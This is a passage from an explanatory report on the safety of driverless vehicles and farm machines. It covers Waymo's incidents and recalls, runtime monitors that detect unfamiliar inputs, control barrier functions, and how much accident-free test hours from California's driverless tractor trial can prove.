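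In April 2026, California's Department of Motor Vehicles approved rules that require driverless car companies to answer calls from emergency officials within 30 seconds, according to California Insider's *New California DMV Rules Allow Autonomous Vehicles to Be Cited*. Officials can also electronically order driverless cars to leave or avoid an area within two minutes, and a company whose cars fail to comply may lose its permit.

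### Flooded roads and closed freeway lanes

Four months after the power cut, a Waymo car made the opposite mistake by driving on when it should have stopped. According to *Waymo recalls almost 3,800 robotaxis after flooding incident in San Antonio* (Navarro and Clayton, 2026), floodwater in San Antonio, Texas, swept the empty car into a creek on 20 April 2026. Nobody was hurt.

Waymo described the fault in a recall notice to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal regulator for vehicle safety. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026) records that the car, on a road with a 40 mph speed limit, detected water that might be too deep to cross, slowed down and drove on. The perception system had therefore detected the danger, and the fault was in how the car responded.

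The recall covered 3,791 vehicles. As a temporary remedy, Waymo narrowed the operating domain, using weather controls and map changes to keep cars away from fast roads that might flood. SFist (2026) reported that about two weeks after the recall, Waymo suspended service in San Antonio and three other southern cities because of extreme weather and problems with cars entering flooded areas. The narrower domain was apparently not enough, and it relies on Waymo predicting where water will collect, which is difficult in a sudden storm.

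Closed freeway lanes have been a more persistent problem. In June, Waymo recalled about 4,000 cars after 13 incidents involving freeway construction zones, according to Roads & Bridges' *Why Did Waymo Pull Its Robotaxis Off Highways?*. The company had already stopped using freeways but later returned to them. Eleven more incidents followed between 1 October and 9 November, according to documents for Waymo's next recall cited in Rivers (2026), *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*. None caused a collision or an injury. The second recall covers 4,488 vehicles, and the remedy for now is again to keep them off freeways.

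### Waymo's crash rates

Despite these failures, Waymo's cars have far fewer serious crashes than human drivers. Waymo's safety page covers 271.3 million driverless miles up to June 2026. The counts in the table are derived from the differences and percentages on that page.

| Type of crash | Expected with human drivers | Waymo | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | about 58 | about 3 | 95% |
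| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | about 437 | about 80 | 82% |
| Any injury | about 1,024 | about 183 | 82% |

Waymo counts its own crashes, regardless of fault, from the reports it must file with NHTSA. For the human rate, it uses police records and mileage estimates from the counties where it operates. It gives more weight to the areas where its cars drive most, since crash rates differ between neighbourhoods. It also raises the human rate for injury crashes, because people don't report about 32 percent of them to the police. Without that correction, the reduction in injury crashes would still be about 74 percent.

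The human drivers in the comparison include drunk and distracted ones, so the figures do not show that Waymo's cars are safer than a careful, sober driver. The method also does not adjust for the time of day. Three serious crashes is a small count, so chance may explain part of the gap, but the true reduction is probably at least 85 percent. Waymo did the analysis itself, though outsiders can check it against the public crash reports.

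These rates provide strong evidence about ordinary driving on city streets but little about the December failure, because the comparison counts only crashes in which something touched the Waymo car. If a car held up an ambulance for 40 minutes, the delay would not be counted, even if the patient died. The human benchmark also excludes freeways, where Waymo's cars entered construction zones.

### What American road rules compel

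Federal law does not require a company to have its software's driving approved before the cars go on the road, but NHTSA's *Standing General Order on Crash Reporting* requires named manufacturers and operators to report certain crashes of automated vehicles. According to PolicyRisk's *NHTSA Wants More Data on Robotaxi Crashes*, the order covers crashes that, for example, killed somebody or set off an airbag, if the system was engaged in the 30 seconds before the crash.

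A car that stops at a dark signal and hits nothing falls outside that order. The public learned about the December stops from videos, city officials and the state commission, which had defined stoppage events in 2024 and required companies to report them. Waymo still claimed at first that its numbers were confidential. Axios' *Waymo stays mum on stalled robotaxi numbers and blackout timeline* (2026) reports that at a conference before the commission on 9 January, Waymo's representative spoke of a "small number of instances" in which stalled cars had obstructed emergency vehicles. The company released the total three weeks later, after the judge in charge had asked for it in writing.

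A recall does not require a crash. When a manufacturer finds a safety defect, it has to tell NHTSA what the defect is, how it was found and how it will be fixed. NHTSA can also open its own investigation. The Waymo recall created a public record and a legal duty to finish the repair. No car went to a garage for it, because Waymo owns all its cars and had applied the temporary flood remedy on the day of the incident. When Waymo's report described no final remedy, NHTSA told the company to submit an amended report. There is no comparable public record for mines and farms.

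The two freeway recalls show that a failure can recur after it becomes public. California went further on 11 November 2026 and barred Waymo's driverless cars from the state's freeways. The ban lasts until the company demonstrates that it has taken effective corrective action, according to Associated Press' *California bans Waymo autonomous vehicles from state freeways* (2026). This requirement is close to compulsory testing before deployment, but the state imposed it only after cars had driven into places where people were working.

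NHTSA is also planning national tests. In a July interview carried in Claims Journal's *US Takes Aim at Autonomous Car Mishaps in Safety Rulemaking Push* (2026), its head, Jonathan Morrison, said the agency would identify "behavioral competencies" for driverless cars and ways to measure them, and that it hoped to complete the rules before the current presidential term ends. He said manufacturers should be able to know "with certainty" whether a vehicle complies. The first step is only a request for public comment.

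That kind of certainty requires a fixed test, and the barrel experiment showed how a developer can prepare for one without making a machine much safer. A test of one car at one dark signal would also have missed the December failure, since Waymo's cars could nearly always cross such a signal when remote staff answered promptly. The federal agenda entry for the rule, published by OMB, the White House budget office, allows broader tests. It says they should address the "concept of operations", which could include how many cars the remote staff can help at once. NHTSA could then require a company to simulate a citywide power cut and show how long its cars would wait.

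## Detecting unfamiliar inputs while the machine is running

No test programme will include every unusual condition, such as a moth, a flooded road or a power cut, so engineers also try to make machines detect unfamiliar inputs as they work and respond more cautiously. Software called a runtime monitor checks the machine's inputs or behaviour and can slow or stop the machine. A typical monitor for a camera system scores how unusual each image is and raises an alarm when the score passes a threshold.

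### Three ways to score an image

The simplest score needs nothing beyond the classifier itself. Hendrycks and Gimpel (2016), in *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks*, used the largest of the shares that a classifier assigns to its classes, known as the maximum softmax probability:

MSP = max_i p_i

Here p_i is the share for class i, from the formula given earlier. If no class stands out, the MSP is low and the monitor treats the image as unfamiliar. Unfamiliar images can also have a high MSP. A network that Hendrycks and Gimpel trained on handwritten digits classified random noise with an average "confidence" of 91 percent. But real digits usually had an even higher MSP, so it could separate most of them from the noise.

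Liu, Owens and colleagues (2020), in *Energy-based Out-of-distribution Detection*, proposed a different calculation from the class scores z behind those shares:

E = −log Σ_j exp(z_j)

This "energy" is low when any class has a high score, and it rises when all the scores are low. The billboard in the earlier example scored 6 for "ground" and 1 for each other class, so its MSP is 97 percent and its energy is about −6. A clear picture of soil might score 12 for "ground" and 7 for each other class. Its MSP is also 97 percent, because the gaps between the scores are the same, but its energy is about −12. A threshold at −9 would flag the billboard but not the soil. Liu and colleagues found a similar pair of real images. The familiar image had an MSP of 100 percent and an energy of −11.19, and the unfamiliar one had an MSP of 99 percent and an energy of −7.11.

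The third score uses the network's features, the list of numbers it computes just before the class scores. Lee, Lee and colleagues (2018), in *A Simple Unified Framework for Detecting Out-of-Distribution Samples and Adversarial Attacks*, measured how far an image's features lie from those of the nearest known class, using the Mahalanobis distance:

D² = (f − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (f − μ)

Here, f is the image's list of features, μ is the average list for the class, and Σ is now the covariance matrix, which records how much the features normally vary and how they vary together. The formula measures distance in units of normal variation. Suppose one feature usually varies by 1 and another by 0.1, independently. An image that differs from the average by 1 in only the first feature has a distance of 1, which is ordinary, but the same difference in only the second gives a distance of 10.

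### Thresholds and false alarms

Researchers usually compare scores by their AUROC, the area under a curve that plots the detection rate against the false-alarm rate at every threshold. The AUROC equals the probability that a randomly chosen unfamiliar input scores as more unusual than a randomly chosen familiar one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1.

A working monitor has only one threshold at a time, so a second measure is the false-alarm rate at 95 percent detection. The tester sets the threshold so that the monitor flags 95 percent of the unfamiliar inputs, then measures the share of familiar inputs it also flags. The usual abbreviation, FPR95, can mislead anyone comparing products. *Robust Uncertainty Estimation for Classification of Maritime Objects* (2023) notes that some studies use it for this false-alarm rate and others for the share of unfamiliar inputs missed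 when the monitor accepts 95 percent of familiar ones, often without stating which.

A monitor with a low false-alarm rate can still raise too many false alarms to be useful on a machine. A monitor that checks 10 images a second for 10 hours a day makes 360,000 decisions, so a false-alarm rate of 0.1 percent produces 360 false alarms a day. If each one stopped a tractor for the 23 seconds that Deere's remote reviewers need, the tractor would lose about 2.3 hours a day.

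The table shows what a monitor with an excellent AUROC of 0.99 could achieve at different thresholds if the scores of familiar and unfamiliar images follow bell curves of equal width.

| False-alarm rate | False alarms in 10 hours | Unfamiliar images detected |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 18,000 | 95% |
| 1% | 3,600 | 83% |
| 0.1% | 360 | 58% |
| 0.01% | 36 | 33% |

A farmer might put up with 36 stops a day, but at that setting the monitor misses two thirds of the unfamiliar images.

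### Waiting for several alarms in a row

Reacting only when several consecutive images raise an alarm reduces false stops, but by much less than it would if false alarms were independent. In that case, requiring three in a row would cut the rate from one in a thousand to one in a billion, or about one false stop in seven and a half years of daily work. But consecutive images are nearly identical, so an odd shadow that triggers one alarm will probably trigger the next. If the chance of a false alarm straight after another is 80 percent, the 360 daily false alarms come in about 72 bursts averaging five images each. About 46 of those bursts last for at least three images, so the tractor still stops about 46 times a day.

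The rule also delays detection and makes it less likely. The third image arrives 0.2 seconds after the first, and a haul truck at 40 kilometres an hour covers about 2 metres in that time. If the rule required ten images, the truck would travel 10 metres. And if the monitor flags each image of an unfamiliar object with a probability of 58 percent, independently, it will flag all of the first three only about 20 percent of the time. The monitor may get more chances as the machine approaches the object, but the machine will have less room to stop each time.

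A cumulative sum, or CUSUM, wastes less of the evidence. It keeps a running total g, which it updates with each new score e:

g_new = max(0, g_old + e − ν − k)

Here ν is the normal average score and k is a small allowance for chance variation. If ν is 1, k is 0.5 and the alarm level is 5, a run of images that each score 2 raises an alarm after ten images, while a single image that scores 6.5 raises it at once. In theory, a CUSUM suits slow changes such as dust building up on a lens. *OOD-RL-Bench* (Mittag, Dazeley and Vamplew, 2026) compared eight detectors on nine kinds of fault in a simulated lunar lander, and the CUSUM did no better than guessing on average. It was not the best of the eight even for gradual drift. The test covers only one simulated vehicle and one set of settings, so the result may not hold for other machines, and a maker would have to try the method on its own.

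### Monitors before and after deployment

The review by Hodge and colleagues says engineers should plan from the start how a machine will detect unfamiliar inputs. When they specify the machine, they should also set a measurable requirement for the monitor, such as a maximum false-alarm rate at a given detection rate, because nobody can test a requirement for "a robust detector". While collecting data, they can use the monitor's scores to find gaps in the data or wrongly labelled images. During verification, they can use the scores to find the parts of the operating domain where the network is uncertain, and then collect more data or shrink the domain.

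The machine needs monitors that detect both sudden and gradual changes. A lighting failure in a warehouse takes effect within a second, but the crops around a farm robot grow over weeks, so the scene can change without any single image looking odd. A lasting change may require retraining both the network and the monitor and revising the safety case, the documented argument that the machine is safe enough.

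The monitor must also be fast. Hodge and colleagues found that very few papers report how long their detectors take to run, and even fewer give the worst-case time. An alarm that usually takes 50 milliseconds but occasionally takes a second would be little use on a truck approaching an intersection.

They also warn against equating "unfamiliar" with "unsafe". A robot trained in buildings with white ceilings can drive safely under a black one, but a general-purpose monitor may well raise an alarm. Too many such alarms slow the machine and make its operators distrust the monitor. Ideally the monitor would react only to features that matter for the task, but someone has to decide in advance which features those are.

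### Control barrier functions

A machine can respond to some alarms without stopping. *ATOM-CBF* (Yun and Azizan, 2025) describes a method from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology in which a vehicle keeps a wider margin from obstacles as its perception becomes less certain.

The method builds on control barrier functions. An engineer writes a function h(x) of the machine's state x that is positive or zero when the state is safe and negative when it is not. The controller must then satisfy

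dh/dt ≥ −κ(h)

where κ is zero when h is zero and rises with h. The machine may approach the limit of safety, but it has to approach more slowly the closer it gets. Suppose a vehicle is driving straight at a wall and must stay at least 5 metres away. Then h = d − 5, where d is the distance in metres, and h shrinks at exactly the vehicle's speed. If κ(h) = 0.5h, the speed limit is 0.5(d − 5) metres a second. That allows 10 metres a second at a distance of 25 metres, 2 at 9 metres and none at 5. A safety filter compares each command from the ordinary controller with this limit. If a command breaks the limit, the filter substitutes the nearest command that doesn't.

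All this assumes that the distance d is known exactly. If d is instead a neural network's estimate, which may be wrong by up to ε metres, the cautious speed limit is 0.5(d − ε − 5). With ε at 4 metres, the vehicle may travel at 8 metres a second when the estimate is 25 metres and must stop when it is 9. An earlier version of the method uses a value of ε that engineers fix in advance. It protects the vehicle only while the real error stays within ε, and the error is likely to exceed ε on unfamiliar inputs.

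### How the margin grows in ATOM-CBF

Yun and Azizan calculate the margin afresh for every sensor reading. Before deployment, they run the network on familiar data with known answers. For each reading they divide the network's error by a measure of its uncertainty, and they keep the largest ratio, φ. In operation, the margin is φ multiplied by the current uncertainty. (The vehicle estimates both its distance from the obstacle and the obstacle's direction, so there are two ratios, which the method combines into one margin.)

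The experiments used two measures of uncertainty. The first, a deep ensemble, measures how much the outputs of five networks trained from different random starting points differ. The second, SCOD, needs only one network and compares its response to the new reading with a stored summary of its responses to the training data. In one experiment, SCOD's average uncertainty on familiar data was 4.28. Multiplying this by the ratio for distance, 0.0369, gives about 16 centimetres for the distance part of the margin. Unfamiliar obstacles multiplied the uncertainty by roughly two and a half, which increased this part to about 39 centimetres.

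That experiment used a simulated model racing car with a lidar. The network had trained on round obstacles with a radius of 10 to 50 centimetres. The test used squares, triangles and stars with sides of 1.5 to 2 metres. The barrier function required the car's heading to stay outside the angle covered by the obstacle, which is arcsin(r/d) on each side of its centre for an obstacle of radius r at distance d. The baseline was an ordinary control barrier function with no margin for error, and it had no collisions with familiar obstacles. The table gives the results of 1,000 runs of each method with unfamiliar obstacles.

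| | No margin | ATOM-CBF with SCOD | ATOM-CBF with ensemble |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reached the goal | 63.6% | 96.1% | 33.7% |
| Got stuck | 18.4% | 3.9% | 66.3% |
| Collided | 18.0% | 0% | 0% |
| AUROC of the uncertainty measure | – | 0.956 | 0.997 |

The ensemble detected unfamiliar obstacles better, but it made the car much less useful because its uncertainty rose so much that the margin often left the car no permitted way forward. A maker that chose its monitor by AUROC alone would have picked the ensemble, which was the wrong choice here.

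In the second experiment, a simulated four-legged robot used a camera. The network had trained on a high-contrast sphere and was tested on a cube in washed-out light that imitated fog. Without a margin, the robot collided in 97 percent of 100 trials, compared with 2 percent in familiar conditions. With either version of ATOM-CBF, it never collided. But the robot had no destination, and its ordinary controller was designed to steer it into the cube, so a robot that stayed still would also have avoided every collision.

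### What the collision figures support

No collisions occurred in the experiments, but the theory behind the filter guarantees safety only if the margin is at least as large as the real error. With SCOD, the true distance lay within the predicted range in only 20.6 percent of the time steps, so the margin was usually too small for the guarantee to hold. The car probably avoided the obstacle because even a rough margin was enough to turn it away in time. The filter can also violate its own safety condition when no command satisfies it, although the calculation penalizes this heavily. Zero collisions in 1,000 runs would be quite likely even if the true rate were one in 1,000, and the 100 trials with the robot are weaker evidence still of a low collision rate.

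More seriously, Yun and Azizan did not test a fixed margin. They show that some margin is much better than none, but a constant margin of 39 centimetres, or a lower speed throughout, might have prevented the collisions as well. Without those comparisons, we can't tell how much measuring uncertainty helped the car.

The balance between safety and usefulness also depended on how many calibration readings with unusually high or low uncertainty Yun and Azizan discarded before calculating φ. When they kept nearly all the readings, the ratio for distance more than doubled and the SCOD car reached its goal in only 28.3 percent of runs, though it still never collided. They compared these settings on the unfamiliar obstacles themselves, but a tractor maker would have to choose one without knowing what its tractors would meet.

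Each simulation contained one stationary obstacle, and the filter was given its radius. The filter's equations assume that the vehicle reaches the commanded speed and turning rate instantly, which is reasonable for a model car but wrong for a loaded haul truck. Yun and Azizan list trials on real hardware as future work.

### Unfamiliar objects that look familiar

The main objection to such monitors is that they can miss the same differences between inputs as the networks they monitor. Li, Lu and colleagues (2025) argue in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* that a low MSP means the network does not clearly favour one known class, and a large Mahalanobis distance means the features are unusual, but neither directly shows whether the input is of a new kind. They trained a network on aeroplanes, cats and trucks, then tested it on dogs. Training had not required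 the network to learn features that separate dogs from cats, so the features of the two overlapped, and the Mahalanobis score had an AUROC of 0.537, barely better than guessing.

Larger networks have the same problem, but less severely. Li and colleagues tested 14 models trained on a large standard set of photographs. When thresholds were set to accept 95 percent of familiar images, methods based on the class scores, including MSP and energy, also accepted more than 60 percent of unfamiliar images on average. Rejecting the other 5 percent of familiar images would still cause 18,000 false alarms in the tractor's ten-hour day. Changing the threshold to reduce false alarms would make the monitor miss more unfamiliar images.

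These results are consistent with the high AUROCs in ATOM-CBF. Monitors tend to do well on large differences, and a two-metre star produces very different lidar readings from a small circle. An object that closely resembles a known class is harder to detect and more dangerous, because the network will probably misclassify it with confidence. If a tractor's network labels a person in brown overalls as "ground", the features it computes may be much like those of ordinary soil.

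An ensemble of several networks can fail to detect unfamiliar inputs. Li and colleagues point out that uncertainty about a network's parameters shrinks as the familiar data grows. With enough data, the ensemble's members can agree even on unfamiliar inputs. Hodge and colleagues consider ensembles inadequate for most safety-critical monitoring in operation, but suitable for verification and for less critical functions.

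### Thresholds need examples

Makers can set a monitor's threshold using only familiar data, as Liu and colleagues did. This fixes the false-alarm rate, at least while conditions stay the same. It doesn't show how often the monitor will detect unfamiliar inputs, which makers can measure only with examples of such inputs. Lee and colleagues note that these examples are often impossible to obtain in advance. The monitor therefore has the same problem as the pre-deployment tests it is meant to make up for.

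Training the network with an extra class for "anything else" does not solve this problem. Li and colleagues trained a network to recognise keyboards and porcupines, with cups and skyscrapers as examples of everything else. It correctly put bottles and cans in the extra class but had trouble with hamsters and mice, which are more like porcupines than cups. Another approach trains the network to be unsure about a varied collection of odd images. In their test, this improved the detection of most new kinds of object but cut accuracy by more than 10 percent on familiar objects whose appearance had changed. For a tractor that works at dusk, when familiar objects look different, that loss would outweigh the improvement.

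### A slippery road in an ordinary picture

A camera monitor will probably not help when unusual ground looks ordinary on camera, as may have happened in the wet-road collision at Jimblebar. Another kind of monitor predicts how the machine should move after each command and compares that with how it actually moves. This can detect lost grip, but only after the machine has begun to respond differently.

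Small changes are hard to detect this way, as Mittag and colleagues found with a lunar lander. They fitted each detector to 30 normal flights, then introduced a fault a third of the way through each test flight. The best detectors caught noisy or missing sensor readings almost perfectly, within about a step. To imitate a change in mass or friction, they made the lander move further than normal at each step. When the movements were 2.2 times their normal size, the best motion-predicting detector had an AUROC of 0.93 and a false-alarm rate of 17 percent at 95 percent detection. When the movements were only 15 percent too large, its AUROC fell to 0.61 and its false-alarm rate rose to about 70 percent.

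That detector was also slow to raise an alarm. Its developers had cautiously set the threshold at the highest score seen in normal flight, and even with the large change it took an average of 297 of the 334 remaining steps to respond. A simpler detector, based on running statistics such as averages and trends, responded after 27 steps with a slightly lower AUROC of 0.90. A truck's wheel sensors may give a clearer signal than a lander's sensors, but a monitor can't prevent a slide if it needs several seconds of sliding to detect a slippery road.

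### Protection that does not learn

Some simpler protections do not require the machine to recognise that anything is unfamiliar. One is the echo sensor described earlier, such as an ultrasonic sensor or basic lidar. It needs no training examples of people, and engineers can test its range and failure rate with ordinary functional-safety methods.

An echo sensor's main advantage over a learned monitor is that it fails independently of the camera. Suppose a camera system misses one person in 100. A monitor that uses the same network's features and catches 40 percent of those misses would reduce the rate to 6 in 1,000. An echo sensor that also misses one person in 100, but for unrelated reasons, would reduce it to 1 in 10,000. Echo sensors are less useful in thick dust or among orchard branches, for the reasons given earlier. On an open field, though, one is likely to add more protection than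 a monitor that relies on the same camera.

A speed limit protects people even when no detector recognises a hazard as new. Halving the speed cuts the braking distance to a quarter and gives people more time to get out of the way, but a mower then takes about twice as long to mow the same area.

Fences and controlled entry reduce the need for detection by keeping people away, which is much easier at a mine than on a farm. They don't stop driverless trucks inside the fence from hitting each other.

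A learned monitor is still useful for conditions that these measures handle badly, such as fog that gradually obscures a camera's view while the echo sensor detects nothing in range. It could let a machine work at full speed in clear air and slow it as the images deteriorate, which a fixed speed limit cannot do. Slowing down is often better than stopping, since stopped machines can block a road, as Waymo's cars did in San Francisco.

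It is probably safest to let the monitor add restrictions but never remove them. It could lower the speed or widen the margin around an obstacle, but it could not override the echo sensor or raise the site's speed limit. If the monitor mistook an unfamiliar input for a familiar one, the machine would then be no less protected than it was without a monitor. The maker would still have to show that the brakes, the echo sensor and the speed limit are adequate when the monitor raises no alarm.

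## Driverless tractors in California: how much a test record proves

Makers often present long accident-free operation as evidence that a machine is safe. In June 2022 Monarch Tractor, a Californian company that built electric tractors, had a record of more than 1,300 hours without an accident. It had asked the state to let tractors work on farms with nobody on board, but the state refused, partly because it considered the record too short.

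### An operator at the controls

California's workplace safety code requires any farm machine moving under its own power to "have an operator stationed at the vehicular controls". Berg (2022), in *Evaluation of Petition No. 596 to amend title 8 section 3441*, traces the rule to about 1960 and its present wording to 1977. Berg is a deputy chief of Cal/OSHA, which enforces the code. A separate Standards Board writes the code, and the governor appoints its seven members. According to the farm news service Agri-Pulse, the rule was meant to prevent rollovers and stop people from jumping off moving machines.

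The code has a narrow exception for machines that follow a furrow. The operator may walk beside one if it goes no faster than 2 miles an hour and the operator stays within 10 feet of its controls. Federal law has no such rule. Bryan Little of the California Farm Bureau complains that the state's rule covers only agriculture, while similar machines already work in parks and along roadsides without a rider.

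In November 2018 the Association of Equipment Manufacturers (AEM) asked for an exception for any driverless farm machine used according to its manufacturer's instructions. It proposed no tests. The Occupational Safety and Health Standards Board (2019) refused after Cal/OSHA reported that there was very little data to establish a safety record.

Cal/OSHA then began working with Monarch on a way to collect some. On 6 August 2021, after 19 months of negotiation, it granted the company a temporary experimental variance, which is permission to depart from a rule under set conditions. The variance would last up to five years unless Cal/OSHA extended it.

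### Three tractors in two vineyards

The variance covered three tractors at two vineyards in northern California. Each tractor had eight cameras and a neural network that searched the images for people. In autonomous mode, the tractor could go no faster than 3.1 miles (5 kilometres) an hour. It had to give a warning when it detected someone 16 to 33 feet away in its direction of travel, brake when anyone was within 16 feet, and stop before anyone came within 7 feet. Staff had to test these functions in the field before work each day.

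Monarch had to proceed in stages. For the first 500 hours or the first year, whichever took longer, a trained operator rode on the tractor. For the next 500 hours, the operator could get off but had to stay on site with a video feed and a remote stop. The tractors had to have worked in all four seasons by the end of that stage. After that, the operator would still watch the video, and Monarch would report to Cal/OSHA every six months. A single accident, injury or close call would block the move to the next stage. A close call meant somebody had to move quickly because the tractor seemed about to touch them.

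Cal/OSHA let Monarch count 500 hours it had run before the variance began, and approved the second stage in January 2022. By then the company had petitioned the Standards Board for a permanent exception, open to any manufacturer that certified it had completed similar stages. Monarch reported 590 hours of autonomous work, 40,498 detections of people and no injuries.

On 17 February 2022, Cal/OSHA staff visited a test field and found that the workers had been removed from it. Berg wrote that this defeated the purpose of the trial, which was to test whether the tractor could avoid them.

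The 40,498 detections, about 69 an hour, show that somebody was in view, but they do not make up for the missing workers. The total may count the same few people many times, and it leaves out anyone the tractor failed to detect, just as precision did in the barrel experiment.

Kernazitskas (2022), in *Petition File No. 596 Board Staff Evaluation*, recommended that the Board set up an advisory committee to consider changing the rule. The Board instead sided with Cal/OSHA in a 4–3 vote on 16 June (Precision Farming Dealer, 2022). In the Occupational Safety and Health Standards Board decision, the Board called new rules premature until the trial had finished and told staff to follow the trial's progress. Agri-Pulse's *Cal/OSHA board blocks driverless tractors in California* reports that Monarch's chief of staff put the record by then at more than 1,300 operating hours with no accidents, injuries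 or close calls.

### What 1,300 hours can rule out

Suppose that accidents happen at random, at a constant average rate of λ per hour. The chance of having none in n hours is then e^(−λn). If λ is high, a clean record of n hours is very unlikely, so a clean record is evidence that λ is not that high. By the usual convention, testers rule out any rate that would produce a clean record less than 5 percent of the time. The highest rate they cannot rule out is given by

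e^(−λn) = 0.05, so λ = −ln(0.05)/n ≈ 3/n

For 1,300 hours, this zero-failure bound is 0.0023 accidents an hour, or about one every 430 hours. At that rate, a tractor that works 1,000 hours a year would have more than two accidents in that time.

Monarch's tractors may have been far safer than the bound, which is not an estimate. The table shows why the record is not enough to determine whether they were.

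| True accident rate | Chance of no accident in 1,300 hours |
|---|---|
| One per 100 hours | 0.0002% |
| One per 430 hours | 5% |
| One per 1,000 hours | 27% |
| One per 10,000 hours | 88% |
| One per million hours | 99.9% |

A tractor that had an accident every 10,000 hours would probably have passed Monarch's trial. It would still be dangerous in large numbers, because a thousand such tractors would have about a hundred accidents a year.

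Functional safety engineers often require a safety function to fail dangerously less than once in a million hours. Demonstrating this through testing takes about 3 million hours without a dangerous failure. Monarch gathered its 1,300 hours in roughly two years, and at that pace it would have needed about 4,600 years to reach 3 million.

Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock of the RAND Corporation, an American research institute, brought this argument into the debate about driverless vehicles with *Driving to Safety* (2016). Road crashes in the United States then killed about 1.09 people per 100 million miles driven. Kalra and Paddock calculated that driverless cars would have to cover 275 million miles without a death to show, with 95 percent confidence, that their death rate was no higher. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour would need about 12.5 years. Waymo's cars had covered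 nearly 275 million miles by June 2026, though with many versions of their software.

This calculation supports the judgement that 590 hours was too little to show that the tractor was as safe as one with a driver, though Berg did not publish one like it. The Board never said how many hours would be enough. If tractors with drivers seriously injured someone once every 100,000 hours (an invented figure), a maker would need about 300,000 hours without a serious injury to show that its tractor was no worse.

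### Hours that count for less

Even the modest bound of one accident in 430 hours holds only if all 1,300 hours were alike and resembled the tractor's later work.

Test hours with no workers nearby provide almost no evidence of whether a tractor can detect people. If workers were nearby for only 100 of the 1,300 hours, the upper bound on the accident rate near people would be one in 33 hours. Supervision matters too, because Monarch's total probably includes the first stage, when an operator on board could have prevented accidents.

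The trial's conditions made the tractors' task easier in other ways. Everyone who entered the field had to wear a high-visibility vest, and nobody was allowed to lie down or listen to music through headphones. These precautions were sensible, but they excluded the people a tractor is most likely to miss and those least likely to hear it. Monarch also advertised a sensor that shuts the tractor off before it rolls over, but the variance kept driverless tractors off the slopes at one of the two vineyards.

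A new season can change the accident rate. Berg mentions dust on the cameras, condensation on the lenses, extreme temperatures and loss of traction. If 1,200 of the hours were dry and 100 were wet, a grower could learn little from the dry hours about wet ground, where the bound on the accident rate would again be one in 33 hours. The variance required work in all four seasons but set no minimum for each, so a few winter days might have been enough. A new crop raises the same problem, because tractors tested only among vines have not operated near a lettuce crew bending over low plants on open ground.

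A software update can fix one fault and introduce another, so strictly the count of hours should restart from zero after each update. The variance defined the tested technology as one configuration of hardware and software and required Monarch to report upgrades, but it did not state whether an upgrade would reset the hours. If a maker released new software twice a year and each tractor worked 500 hours between releases, it would need 6,000 tractors to reach 3 million hours on one version. Restarting from zero is too strict for a small change, such as a new colour on the operator's screen, but to keep the earlier hours the maker has to show that the change could not have affected safety.

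Finally, the calculation assumes that Monarch heard about every close call. Several Board members doubted this because neither vineyard had a union, and they thought workers there would be afraid to speak up. If workers report only a fraction r of close calls, the bound for close calls rises to 3/(rn). If they report one in ten, 1,300 hours without a report rules out only rates above one close call in 43 hours. Cal/OSHA could interview workers privately under the variance, which might have helped, and cameras could have recorded close calls that workers didn't report.

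### Hours from mines

Driverless machines accumulate operating hours much faster in mines than in vineyards. A fleet of 50 trucks working 20 hours a day logs 365,000 hours a year, so ten such fleets would reach 3 million hours in about ten months. In Agri-Pulse's *Cal/OSHA board to reconsider driverless tractor ban*, AEM's Nick Tindall cites more than nine million miles driven by autonomous mining trucks as a reason to trust driverless machines on farms. The true mileage is probably higher. Pascoe and colleagues' incident rates for Jimblebar imply about half a million driverless truck hours in five years at that mine alone. At an average of 10 miles an hour, the trucks there would have covered about five million miles by 2018.

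Those hours included incidents, so the zero-failure bound doesn't apply to them. An analyst can instead estimate the rates directly from the mine's 432 driverless-truck incidents, which is one advantage of a large fleet.

The rates are a poor guide to orchards, however, because they depend on the mine's radios, stop devices and site rules as well as its trucks. A haul truck may also work for days without coming near anyone on foot, while an orchard tractor may have pickers around it all day.

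Some of the mining evidence is still useful. If a tractor used the same brake controller as a haul truck, the tractor's maker could cite how often that controller had failed. The maker could also base tests on the incidents in which trucks restarted after a lost connection. Neither kind of evidence would show how often the tractor's cameras miss a crouching worker.

### Evidence besides accident-free hours

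Few engineers would judge a tractor on its accident record alone. Bayesian statistics is one way to combine that record with earlier evidence. Suppose the earlier evidence is worth as much as m accident-free hours. With an exponential distribution, the simplest mathematical form for this, the bound falls from 3/n to 3/(m + n). If m is 100,000, the bound is one accident in about 34,000 hours. Monarch's 1,300 hours contribute only about 1 percent of the evidence behind that figure, so the dispute becomes whether the earlier evidence deserves so much weight.

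That dispute came up at the advisory committee's first meeting in 2025. Michael Miiller of the California Association of Winegrape Growers asked whether the state could use trials done elsewhere. John Shutske, a farm safety specialist at the University of Wisconsin–Madison, replied that trust in the data matters more than where it comes from, according to Agri-Pulse's *California weighs benefit of standards, proxy data in autonomous agriculture*. He mentioned a Carnegie Mellon study of automated tractors in a Florida orange grove. A Californian regulator could reasonably give such a study more weight for Californian oranges than for lettuce.

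Testing a tractor's parts separately can replace many hours of operation. The braking formula given earlier gives a stopping distance of about 33 centimetres for a tractor moving at 5 kilometres an hour on level ground with a friction coefficient of 0.3. The tractor travels another 46 centimetres if the software takes a third of a second to react. The total of about 80 centimetres is well under the 7 feet (2.1 metres) that the variance required. A day of brake tests on wet soil would be better evidence of stopping distance than 1,300 uneventful hours of operation.

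Detecting people is harder to test. Suppose somebody is in the tractor's path once every ten hours and never steps aside. To cause fewer than one accident per million hours, the tractor must miss fewer than one person in 100,000, and proving that directly takes about 300,000 staged encounters without a miss. If the tractor has two detectors that fail independently, each may miss one person in 316, which takes about 950 trials per detector without a miss to prove. This smaller number is enough only if the failures are independent, so the maker would also have to test the two detectors together in dust and with people behind branches.

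Igino Cafiero of John Deere told the committee that simulation could supplement field trials. It can generate the number of encounters needed, but the limits on simulated scores described earlier still apply.

Near misses give information sooner because they are more common than injuries. If there are 100 close calls for every injury, then 1,300 hours without a close call would rule out injury rates above one in about 43,000 hours. Nobody knows the ratio for driverless tractors, and it probably differs between a slow mower and a fast sprayer. Shutske wants manufacturers to record what a machine detected and how it responded. A record that a tractor encountered 5,000 people and always stopped at least 8 feet away would be far more persuasive than a count of hours without contact, if somebody had checked the video for people the tractor failed to detect.

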